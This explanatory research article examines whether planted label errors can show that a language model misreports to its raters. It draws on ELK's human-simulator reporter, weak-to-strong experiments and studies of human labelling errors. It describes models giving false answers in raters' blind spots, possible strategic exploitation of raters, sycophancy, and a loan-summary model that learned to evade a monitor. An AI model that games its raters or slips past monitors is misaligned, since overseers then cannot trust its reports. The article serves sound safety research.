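# What planted label errors can and cannot show about models that misreport to their raters

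## Planted-error tests and what they are meant to show

In a planted-error test, an experimenter puts deliberate mistakes into the judgements that a machine-learning model learns from, then checks where the trained model's false answers fall. Large language models commonly learn in part from such judgements. A *rater*, who may be a person or a second model standing in for one, marks answers as right or wrong or gives them a score, and training pushes the model towards answers that are rated highly.

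When a rater reliably mistakes a false answer for a true one, training favors the false answer. AI safety researchers worry that models will learn to give such answers even when they have the knowledge to give true ones. A false answer from a model that has that knowledge is a *misreport*. A set of cases in which the rater cannot tell right from wrong, or reliably judges wrongly, is a *blind spot*.

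If a model misreports mostly in its rater's blind spots, it may be exploiting the rater by giving false answers where the rater won't catch them. Planted errors make this pattern easy to look for, because an experimenter who creates a blind spot knows exactly what it covers. How strongly the pattern supports exploitation depends on what else could produce it, and the theory behind these tests already includes one other explanation.

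### The SmartVault and its two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI system runs the building's sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose forecast video looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. Some lead to a video of a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, and others because someone has left a fake on the pedestal or tampered with the camera.

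If tampering produced the video, the predictor must contain some trace of the tampering, or it could not predict what the video shows. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on easy scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can see everything that happens. They hope it will still answer truthfully in scenarios they cannot follow.

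Training may produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* reports, in human terms, what the predictor represents as true. If the predictor stores what lies at each point in space, the direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that belief.

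On the easy scenarios both reporters give the same answers, so the labels cannot be used to tell them apart. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a write-up of a contest for solutions to the problem, contains a minimal case in which their answers differ. Two worlds produce the same video, but in one the diamond is safe and in the other a thief has hacked the camera and taken the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

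The human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would give, which is true for the safe diamond and false for the stolen one. It does not need to want anything to do this. Christiano and colleagues point out that their questions concern objective facts about the world, not what an AI is trying to do or whether it is lying.

### Why rater mistakes favour the human simulator

So far the labels have all been correct. Christiano and colleagues observe that once the human labellers make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. Their appendix on data errors emphasizes systematic errors, which a good model of the rater could predict. A random misclick gives the simulator no such advantage, since nothing in the video predicts it.

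Real raters can be consistently wrong. For *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples from a task on which pretrained language models far outperform people. Their labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60% accurate on the 100 test examples and 53.8% on the 48 training examples. A reporter that always told the truth would disagree with 40% of those test labels. Training that rewarded only agreement would therefore favor a reporter that predicted the annotators' labels, since it could match all of them.

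Besides agreement with the labels, the outcome of training depends on inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions, often simpler ones, over others that fit equally well. A bias towards the direct translator would allow for some labelling errors. Let *k* be the number of systematically wrong labels, *m* the penalty the direct translator receives for each mismatch, and *B* its advantage from inductive bias, in the same units. Training then favours the direct translator when *km* < *B* and the human simulator when *km* > *B*. If *B* is zero, one systematic error is enough to favour the human simulator. If *B* is negative, because simulating a person is easier than translating, training favours the human simulator even when the labels are perfect.

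That last possibility is one reason Christiano and colleagues treat data errors as a secondary concern. They also think the errors are partly fixable. Training could penalise an answer only when a person confidently judges it worse than an alternative. An AI critic could point out how a human label might be mistaken, so that people abstain when in doubt. Developers could also search for the few labels that push the reporter towards simulation, then correct or discard them. The standard is demanding. If a reporter needs 10,000 labels, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is clearly tolerable, and for larger datasets they contemplate one error in a billion. They acknowledge in the appendix that others, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, consider data errors much more central to the problem.

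In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest, more hopefully, that a model may not learn its raters' errors if honest behaviour is the simplest pattern that nearly fits the feedback. They expect systematic errors to be harder to avoid, because a single crude rule, such as agreeing with the user, can remove a lot of training loss. Both tendencies seem to be real. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong models on weaker models' labels and found that the strong models appeared to overfit to their supervisors' errors. Harris and colleagues cite the same study as an example of strong models avoiding some of those errors.

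### How a planted-error test runs

The data-error argument makes a prediction that an experimenter can check. Plant a systematic error, and false answers should appear where the error is. The test goes like this:

1. Choose questions with *ground truth*, meaning right answers that the experimenter knows independently of the rater.
2. Corrupt some of the labels by a rule. Where training uses scores instead of labels, build the flaw into the scoring.
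3. Train a model on the result, and ideally a second one on clean labels for comparison.
4. Confirm that the model knows the right answers to the questions it gets wrong.
5. Compare the rate of misreports inside the corrupted set with the rate outside it, preferably on questions that the model did not see in training.

Skipping the comparison in step 3 can mislead an experimenter, as a result from Harris and colleagues shows. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct, with a reward that mimicked a suggestible evaluator. When the user's answer was wrong, rejecting it earned 1 and accepting it earned a suggestibility score, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. The model's false-positive rate, their measure of false agreement, was 47.4% before any training and 47.9% after training on this reward alone. An experimenter who looked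 only at the finished model would have found false answers that matched the evaluator's weakness, and might have blamed the reward even though it had barely changed the rate.

Step 4 is the hardest. Christiano and colleagues count a bad answer as a failure to report knowledge only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. In their view, the most convincing sign that a model knows this is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while denying that the event happened. Few question-and-answer datasets provide evidence this clear.

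Experimenters often ask a language model the same question twice to see whether it misreports. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first ask a question neutrally to record what the model believes, then ask it again under pressure, for example in a role that rewards a false answer. They treat a contradiction as a candidate lie and pass it to a second model, which has the ground truth and removes borderline cases. About 25% of the labels changed at that stage. The problem was worst for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, where many changes of answer that had looked like lies were probably random variation. Researchers can also use a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect what the model represents. With either method, the count of misreports already contains some error before anyone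 compares it with the rater's mistakes.

### A worked example

*HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated school pupils, gives the example of a student who walks between two towns 300 metres apart, going at 10 metres a minute and returning at 15. The pupil has to find the average speed for the round trip. The walk takes 30 minutes out and 20 minutes back, so the answer is 600 ÷ 50 = 12 metres a minute. A tempting mistake is to average the two speeds and answer 12.5.

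In a hypothetical test, an artificial rater always makes that mistake. An experimenter trains a model on the rater's labels and then tests it on 1,000 new questions. The rater's labels are wrong on 100 of them, all round trips, and right on the other 900. The 100 wrong labels are the planted errors. In a neutral setting the model solves all 1,000 questions, so every false answer it gives the rater counts as a misreport. It misreports on 90 of the 100 questions with planted errors and on 45 of the other 900.

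| | Misreports | True answers | Total | Misreport rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| No planted error | 45 | 855 | 900 | 5% |
| All questions | 135 | 865 | 1,000 | 13.5% |

The *blind-spot correlation* is the degree to which misreports concentrate in the rater's blind spots. A common way to put it in one number is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Call the four inner cells *a* = 90, *b* = 10, *c* = 45 and *d* = 855. Then

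φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)]

which here is 76,500 / 102,517, or about 0.75. Phi is 0 when the misreport rate is the same inside and outside the planted set. It reaches 1 only when the model misreports on every planted question and on no other.

Phi also depends on the share of questions in which the experimenter plants errors. With the same rates of 90% and 5%, it would be about 0.85 if half the questions carried planted errors, and about 0.36 if only 1% did. Two experiments with different shares can therefore produce very different values of phi for models that behave identically, so experimenters should report the two rates alongside it.

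In the table, 90 of the 135 misreports are on planted questions. If misreports fell at random, only 13 or 14 would be, so something other than coincidence connects the model's false answers to the rater's mistakes.

### Three mechanisms behind one table

The simplest explanation is *label copying*. In training, round-trip questions were paired with the midpoint of the two speeds, and the model learned that association. This requires no representation of a rater. The 45 misreports elsewhere could be answers to questions that resemble round trips closely enough to trigger the same response, and the ten true answers could be to round-trip questions with unfamiliar wording.

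A model that merely copies its labels can still pass the check on what it knows. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer network to add four-digit numbers, and gave it random wrong answers for 5% of its 40,000 training sums. The trained network reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and got nearly all the other sums right, which puts phi on its training data close to 1. When the researchers decoded the network's second layer, they found the correct first digit for about half of the corrupted sums and the memorised wrong digit for only about a tenth, though the wrong digit became dominant in later layers.

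In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, with up to 80% of the labels wrong. The networks' raw output was badly corrupted, but keeping only the dominant frequency in each neuron's weights recovered a network that was almost always right on new sums. Both studies used small networks and random errors, which a network can only memorise one by one, so they are a weak guide to how a large language model would learn a rule. They do show that a network can compute the right answer internally and output the wrong one, even when it has no audience to respond to.

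*Rater simulation* requires the model to do more. The model represents this particular rater, infers that the rater averages speeds, and answers as the rater would, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault. On this account, the 45 stray misreports occur on questions where the model wrongly expects the rater to err. Models can learn to do something like this when researchers train them to. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models to infer the misconception behind a wrong answer and to produce the wrong answers that a given misconception leads to.

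Jiang and colleagues had a model predict, from a student's past record, how that student would respond to the next question. On three datasets, the simulated answers matched the real ones in being right or wrong for 75%, 61% and 63% of the student–question pairs. Models that only role-played a student matched at most 53%, 52% and 48%. Jiang and colleagues argue that a model must know the correct solution to judge where a learner will depart from it. If so, a knowledge check cannot rule out rater simulation either, since the simulation uses that knowledge. One of their measures of how well simulated errors match real ones in tutoring dialogues is the Matthews correlation, which for a two-by-two table is phi. In student simulation, a high value means the simulation is faithful.

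The remaining mechanism is *exploitation*, in which the model misreports because the rater will believe the false answer and the model gains something by it. This is close to strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes as a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. An exploiting model answers 12.5 because this rater will approve, and it makes stray errors when it misjudges what the rater will accept.

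Label copying and rater simulation are both *imitation*, in which the model reproduces the rater's errors without aiming to deceive. Exploitation can produce the same answer, but the model gives it for a different reason. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The owner now believes something false, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. A bluffing poker player acts on a view of what the opponent will believe, and would play differently if that view changed. One way to probe the difference is to watch whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical, and experimenters can attempt similar interventions on models.

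Rewarding a model for approval, instead of training it to match labels, does not remove the ambiguity. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, distinguish models that imitate human mistakes from models that produce false claims which people rate highly. Even the highly rated false claims need not be exploitation, though they sound more like it. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications and was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which earned reward without triggering the monitor. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues would still guess that the model had acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities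 harshly, without any deeper awareness of why.

Three limits therefore apply to a result like the 0.75 in the example. First, the experimenter can count misreports only in a *visible blind spot*, where ground truth exists. Canavan and colleagues note that it would be missing for real tasks beyond human ability. Second, planted errors may differ from *natural errors*, which raters make unprompted. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats natural errors as a structured outcome of human judgement and effort. Third, a model that merely imitates its rater can produce the same correlation as a model that exploits the rater.

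## Weak-to-strong experiments with errors of different structure

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, published by OpenAI researchers in December 2023, showed that a model can reproduce its rater's mistakes in a setting where deception would make no sense. The researchers used a small language model in place of the human rater and trained a much larger model on its labels. In some experiments they kept the share of wrong labels fixed but changed which labels were wrong, and this changed the larger model's behaviour.

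### Weak-to-strong training and the performance gap

*Weak-to-strong training* means training a more capable model on labels from a less capable one. The OpenAI team fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on questions paired with correct answers, then had it label a second batch of questions. They fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on the correct answers to the second batch. That copy's score is the ceiling, a rough measure of what the larger model can do when its labels are correct.

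The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two possible answers each. The supervisor gets 700 right, the student 780 and the ceiling model 900. The student gets 80 more right than the supervisor, and the ceiling model gets 200 more, so the student's PGR is 80/200, or 0.4. The PGR would be 1 if the student matched the ceiling model's score and 0 if it copied every supervisor answer, including the wrong ones.

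PGR does not show where the student's remaining errors fall. They might fall like this:

| | Student wrong | Student right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor wrong | 160 | 140 | 300 |
| Supervisor right | 60 | 640 | 700 |
| All questions | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The student corrected 140 of its supervisor's mistakes, repeated the other 160 and added 60 of its own, which accounts for the gain of 80. Its error rate is 53% where the supervisor was wrong and 9% where the supervisor was right, and phi is about 0.5. The ceiling model missed only 100 questions, so at least 120 of the student's 220 false answers are to questions that the larger model can get right. This run would count as a success in a study of generalisation, even though an experimenter looking for misreports would find them concentrated on the questions the rater got wrong.

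The real students also corrected some of their supervisors' errors and repeated others. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the language experiments with openly available models and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. A student that never repeated a mistake could agree with its supervisor at most as often as the supervisor was right, but the OpenAI students often agreed more than that. In the example, the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80% (640 + 160 questions).

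With unlimited data, a student trained simply to match its supervisor's labels should learn to copy them perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists the usual explanations for why this doesn't happen in practice. The student may be able to represent more than its supervisor, it may train under heavier regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions), or its training may stop before it has learned the supervisor's errors.

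In the OpenAI runs, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. No examples had been repeated by then, so the student was probably learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes rather than memorising examples through repetition. On the language tasks, stopping each run when the student was most accurate would have added 15 percentage points to PGR, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

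To discourage copying, the team added a *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own current answers. Let *w* be the probability that the supervisor assigns to "correct", and *s* the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards

target = (1 − *α*)*w* + *αs*

where *α* climbs during the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. If the supervisor puts 80% on "correct" and the student leans towards "incorrect", then at *α* = 0.75 the target is 0.2, and training strengthens the student's view instead of the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Students trained this way agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer mistakes. The evidence from EleutherAI is weaker. The loss helped on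 16 of 21 datasets, but the average gain across all of them was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.135). The original effect was also small for models of comparable size.

### Noise and bias in the labels

The cleanest test of copying used linear probes in place of whole language models. The OpenAI team ran SciQ, a collection of science questions, through a mid-sized model and saved its internal representation of each question, a long list of numbers. They built supervisors that could use only the first *k* numbers, trained them on 10,000 questions and had them label 13,000 more. The students could use more of the list, so a student could reproduce its supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers no weight.

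The team then compared three kinds of label:

- **Perfectly simulatable errors.** The labels came straight from the supervisor. Students barely improved on it, and agreed with it far more often than it was right.
- **Random errors.** The team took the right answers and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students ended up much more accurate than their labels.
- **A mixture.** The team took the labels of a supervisor with 300 numbers and added random flips. Students recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips.

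In the mixed case, the students filtered out the errors that nothing could predict and kept the ones that followed from the supervisor's limited view. This is the difference between noise and bias. Code the right answer to question *x* as *y* = +1 or −1, and let *η*(*x*) be the chance that its label is wrong. Over many similar questions, the average label is

*y*(1 − 2*η*(*x*))

If every label has a 30% chance of being wrong, the average label is 0.4*y*. This signal is weaker but still favours the right answer, and more data makes it clearer. Now suppose 30% of the labels are still wrong, but all the errors fall on one recognisable kind of question, which the supervisor always gets wrong. The average label for those questions is −*y*, so more data only reinforces the wrong answer. Where a rater has a blind spot and reliably judges wrongly, *η*(*x*) is above one half.

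The student also has to be able to distinguish the mislabelled region from the other questions. Otherwise, even a perfectly regular error acts as noise. The same labels can therefore be biased for one student and noisy for another, which is why the OpenAI team argued that an error's structure has to be considered relative to the strong model. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) makes a related point theoretically, by separating a supervisor's raw quality from its value to a given student.

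Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, compared noise with bias in the labels of medical images. A model called BiomedCLIP labelled 50,000 images of lymph-node tissue as cancerous or not and got 27.2% of them wrong. The researchers made a second set by flipping 27.2% of the correct labels at random. They then trained small networks on each set of labels plus 10 to 1,000 expert labels. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random cancerous image above a random healthy one. Networks trained on the random errors scored between 0.938 and 0.958. Those trained on BiomedCLIP's errors scored between 0.841 and 0.854, hardly better than BiomedCLIP's own 0.84.

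Xu and colleagues also give a formula for how much information a randomly corrupted label carries. For a balanced two-way choice, it is one minus the entropy of the error rate, in bits. At an error rate of 27.2%, each label carries about 0.16 times as much information as a clean one, so 50,000 of them still carry a lot. A systematic error instead keeps the student's error above a minimum that more labels from the same source cannot lower. The students here were much smaller than their labeller, so this was not weak-to-strong training, but it makes the same comparison between random and systematic errors.

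Random noise can do more damage than bias. On chest X-rays with 15 possible labels, Xu and colleagues found that networks trained on BiomedCLIP's labels beat those trained on random flips by 0.027 to 0.044 AUC. Most of the findings are rare. If 2% of 1,000 X-rays show a condition, flipping 28.3% of the labels for it at random leaves about 14 true positives and 277 false ones. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked normal, but that judgement carried some information about most of the conditions.

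*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports another exception. Reward models trained on human ratings stayed stable when the experimenters shifted the ratings systematically. Random errors did more harm. Accuracy on one benchmark was 0.804 when a quarter of the ratings were random and 0.757 when half were. This is probably because a general shift in ratings can leave the order of two replies unchanged. A systematic error teaches false answers only if it reverses the right answer on cases the student can pick out.

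Theoretical results agree, with a similar qualification. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that a student's error can shrink faster with more data than its teacher's whenever the teacher is imperfectly tuned and its error comes mostly from variance, meaning error that depends on which examples happened to be in its training sample. If the teacher's error comes mostly from bias, this is possible only in some settings.

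### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

The OpenAI team next moved from probes to full fine-tuning. For each of several language tasks they made six sets of labels, all with the same error rate. One set came from the weak model itself. For the others, they started from the right answers and flipped labels according to a rule. A student could predict the errors only if it could detect whatever the rule depended on:

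| Which labels are wrong | What predicts the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the weak model gets wrong | The weak model's limitations |
| A random selection | Nothing |
| Those on the longest prompts | Length |
| Those on the shortest prompts | Length |
| Those the ceiling model is least sure about | The larger model's own uncertainty |
| Those the ceiling model gets right most confidently | The larger model's own confidence |

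The team found that PGR could "vary wildly" between the sets, and that the course of training could vary too. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. With the weak model's own errors, they tended to improve for a while and then start learning the mistakes. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, which is a very simple and consistent pattern, students overfitted to them much faster. This fits the earlier research that *Shape of Thought* (2025) summarises, in which networks learned consistent patterns before they fitted noise.

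The error rate was the same throughout, so these differences must come from which labels were wrong, and in a planted-error test the experimenter chooses those. An experimenter who plants random errors should expect almost no blind-spot correlation on new questions, because even a student that memorised every wrong label couldn't tell which new questions the rater would get wrong. The same student could show a high correlation at the same error rate if the errors were planted on the longest prompts, because it would only have to learn to reverse its answer when the prompt is long, which is just label copying.

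The two rules based on confidence affect whether a false answer counts as a misreport. If the wrong labels fall where the ceiling model is least sure, the student may not know the answers, so its errors there are weak evidence of anything. If they fall where the ceiling model is confidently right, a knowledge check will show that the student knows the right answer to nearly every question on which it copies an error. Its false answers would then look deliberate, but the experimenter chose those questions because a model like the student knows them best.

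Even an experimenter who plants no errors chooses the structure of the label errors by picking a supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, ran weak-to-strong training on 12 pairs of open models and 15 tasks. Before training, they measured how much more similar the two models' answers were than expected from their accuracy. The more alike a supervisor and student were, the less the student gained (*r* = −0.85). The correlation was much weaker but remained after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models (*r* = −0.35).

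Some of the student's false answers match the supervisor's only because the same questions are hard for both models. The student would have given these answers even without training on the supervisor's labels, so a match alone does not show that it learned the error from them. This is another reason to train a comparison model on clean labels.

Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got wrong but that a copy of the student trained on correct answers got right. The weak-to-strong student answered 71.9% of these correctly. The remaining 28% are the best candidates for copied errors on questions that the student could have answered. But following the supervisor also helped. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time.

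### A label written into the prompt

The third OpenAI design made the weak model's labels as easy as possible to copy. The team ended every prompt by stating the weak model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", as the speaker's opinion and asking the student what it thought. The student could match its training labels just by repeating the verdict.

Average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003 with plain training. With the confidence loss it was 0.046 ± 0.108, although the loss produced real generalisation on several tasks. On the original versions of the tasks, the averages were about 0.2 and 0.8 respectively. Copying is by far the most likely explanation for the plain-training result, because the average was almost exactly zero and the label was plainly visible. A student could also get a PGR near zero by correcting some mistakes and making an equal number of new ones.

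A student that copied every label would have a blind-spot correlation of 1. It would answer correctly when the stated opinion was right and falsely when the opinion was wrong, even on questions it could answer correctly without the added sentence. The team trained the student only to match labels and did not reward it for persuading anyone. The experiment therefore shows that label matching is enough to produce a near-perfect match between a model's false answers and its rater's errors. The resulting behavior looks like sycophancy, or like a model telling its rater whatever the rater will accept.

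None of the three designs could have revealed exploitation, because the OpenAI team never varied whether the supervisor would notice a false answer or whether the student would benefit from giving one. Their results therefore aren't evidence against other models exploiting their raters. But they do mean that when an experimenter plants a predictable error, ordinary supervised learning would be expected to reproduce it in the model's answers.

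### Training methods and model size

However, ordinary supervised learning does not always produce it to the same degree. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to school-level maths questions. Plain training gave a PGR of 7%. Keeping only the questions that the small model answered consistently across ten attempts raised PGR to 99%. After the student relabelled some of the discarded questions, PGR reached 120%, meaning that the student beat the model trained on right answers.

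Accuracy changed less dramatically than these figures, rising from 75.2% to 80.3% and then 81.5%. The supervisor and the ceiling were less than six points apart, so a small improvement in accuracy raised PGR a lot. The filter also catches random errors better than systematic ones. Inconsistent answers are a sign of noise, but a mistake that the supervisor makes ten times out of ten will pass. In Shi and colleagues' data, more consistent answers were also more often right, but a planted error that follows a strict rule would be perfectly consistent.

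Other methods rely on the student instead. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied supervisors that had learned a misleading shortcut because some groups were rare in their training data. When weak-to-strong training failed, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about consistently improved its performance.

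The largest recent gains came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days. One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, in effect estimates the supervisor's error rate *η*(*x*) for each example, using features such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the stronger model agrees, and discounts labels where the estimate is high. When Wen and colleagues tried this method on a production model, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. The results on small models still show that the amount of copying depends heavily on how the student is trained, so a blind-spot correlation partly reflects the training method, as well as the model and the labels.

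Larger students agreed less often with their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, even though they have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive. This surprised the OpenAI team. The trend appeared in the language tasks, chess puzzles and reward modelling, and was strongest on the questions that the supervisor got wrong. The team suggested that the errors of smaller models may be hard for large pretrained models to fit, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

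The OpenAI team warned against concluding that more capable models always copy their raters less. Their student models had little reason to have learned the errors a small language model makes. Future models will have been trained on a great deal of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. Imitating a human rater could therefore be easier for them than imitating a weak model was for the students. The team also suspected that the students had been trained on similar tasks during pretraining, which would have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out.

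Human mistakes may differ from planted ones in other ways. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark on which real labelling errors were considerably harder to learn from than simulated ones. Using another capable model as the rater does not avoid the difficulty. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar ability and found that the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even between models from different developers.

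If the OpenAI team's warning is right, a capable model with a human rater could reproduce the rater's errors almost exactly, much like the SciQ student that could see everything its supervisor saw.

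## Inserted errors compared with mistakes people actually make

Experimenters can use a planted-error test to learn about models with human raters only if planted errors affect training roughly as human mistakes do. Several research groups have compared the two directly, in labelled datasets and in code, and found large differences, though not always in the same direction.

### Three kinds of label error

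Suppose an item *x* belongs to class *y*, and a rater has *K* classes to choose from. Researchers sort label errors by what the chance of a wrong label depends on:

| Kind of error | Chance that the rater picks wrong class *j* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | *ε*/(*K* − 1), where *ε* is the error rate | A tiger is as likely to become a CD player as a cheetah |
| Class-based errors | *T*(*y*, *j*) | Tigers often become cheetahs, whatever the photograph shows |
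| Content-based errors | *T*(*y*, *j*, *x*) | A tiger becomes a cheetah when grass hides its stripes |

*AQuA*, a benchmark for error-finding methods (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023), reports that most early research on finding label errors assumed class-based errors. Interest has since moved to content-based errors, which are more realistic. They are also the only kind that can create a narrow blind spot. Random flips give every question the same chance of a wrong label, so a rater with a 10% error rate is 90% reliable on every question. With class-based errors, a rater who is likely to mislabel one tiger is equally likely to mislabel any other.

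Researchers can generate label errors that depend on an item's content, but these errors may not resemble human mistakes. A common method chooses each item's wrong label by projecting the item's features onto random directions. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) argues that random directions may not reproduce the errors of human experts, and instead flips labels based on a model's predictions and uncertainty.

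The choice between random and content-based label errors can change a study's conclusions. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) tested a new medical image classifier against several rivals. When 30% or more of the labels were flipped at random, the new classifier came first on all six datasets. The paper does not report this result for flips that depend on an image's content. Those flips are concentrated on ambiguous images and partly follow the real boundaries between classes, so the classifier can learn them as if they were signal.

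*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) compared artificial label errors with human answers from CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs each labelled by about 50 people. Errors derived from controlled corruptions matched the spread of human answers better than errors from another method did, and mild corruptions generally matched it best.

### Errors taken from human annotators

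Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, planted errors that people had already made. They used TweetNLP, a collection of 1,827 tweets whose 26,435 words and symbols each have a part-of-speech tag. Seventeen experts supplied the tags, and crowd workers later tagged the same tweets. Where a crowd worker's tag differs from the expert's, a researcher can replace the expert's tag with the crowd worker's mistake, and can choose how many tags to replace.

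Chong and colleagues inserted human errors in three ways. The *dissenting label* method randomly picks annotators' tags that disagree with the experts'. The *dissenting worker* method uses all of one annotator's disagreeing tags, then repeats this with other annotators until it reaches the target error rate. The *crowd majority* method uses the tag that most crowd workers chose. For comparison, they also made versions with random flips and with class-based errors. They set each method to eight error rates between 0 and 20%, fine-tuned the language model DeBERTa-v3 on every version, and scored it against both the corrupted tags and the experts' tags.

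With random flips and class-based errors, accuracy against the experts' tags stayed high even at high error rates. But on the more challenging versions with human errors, it fell steadily as the error rate rose, while accuracy against the corrupted tags appeared to improve. Someone without the experts' tags would have thought the model was getting better. Chong and colleagues explain that human errors are correlated with the text, so a model can learn to predict them.

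They also measured how much each kind of error stood out to a trained model. A model's loss on an item is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that it gives to the item's label, so a surprising label produces a high loss. The researchers compared the losses on wrong labels with those on right ones using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move on average to become the other:

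| Source of the errors | TweetNLP | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 5.62 | 5.04 |
| Class-based errors | 5.23 | 4.91 |
| Dissenting label | 4.02 | – |
| Dissenting worker | 3.44 | – |
| Crowd majority | 2.33 | – |
| Real errors, confirmed by crowd workers | – | 2.67 |

Real errors had higher surprisal under the model than correct labels did, but they were only about half as far from correct labels as the artificial errors were. The human-made versions are closer to the real errors, although this comparison is across two different tasks.

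Natural errors can produce a high blind-spot correlation. Chong and colleagues trained a model on the crowd's majority tags, which disagree with the experts on 20.46% of words. A model that was always right would have agreed with the crowd on 79.5% of words. Theirs agreed with the crowd on 89.3% and was right on 82.0%. If the test portion has the same share of crowd errors as the whole collection, the model must have been wrong on 68% to 88% of the words that the crowd got wrong, and on at most about 5% of the others. That puts phi between 0.66 and 0.92, a range that includes the 0.75 in the worked example of the average-speed test, although nobody planted an error or rewarded the model for pleasing a rater.

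Some of those false answers may not be misreports, because Chong and colleagues did not check what the model knew. Some of the crowd's "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous words. But the same kind of model reached 92.8% when only 5% of its tags were human errors, so it could have learned many of the right answers.

### Natural errors in test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated how common natural label errors are in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST to 10.12% for the sketches in QuickDraw. The errors were mainly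 systematic rather than random.

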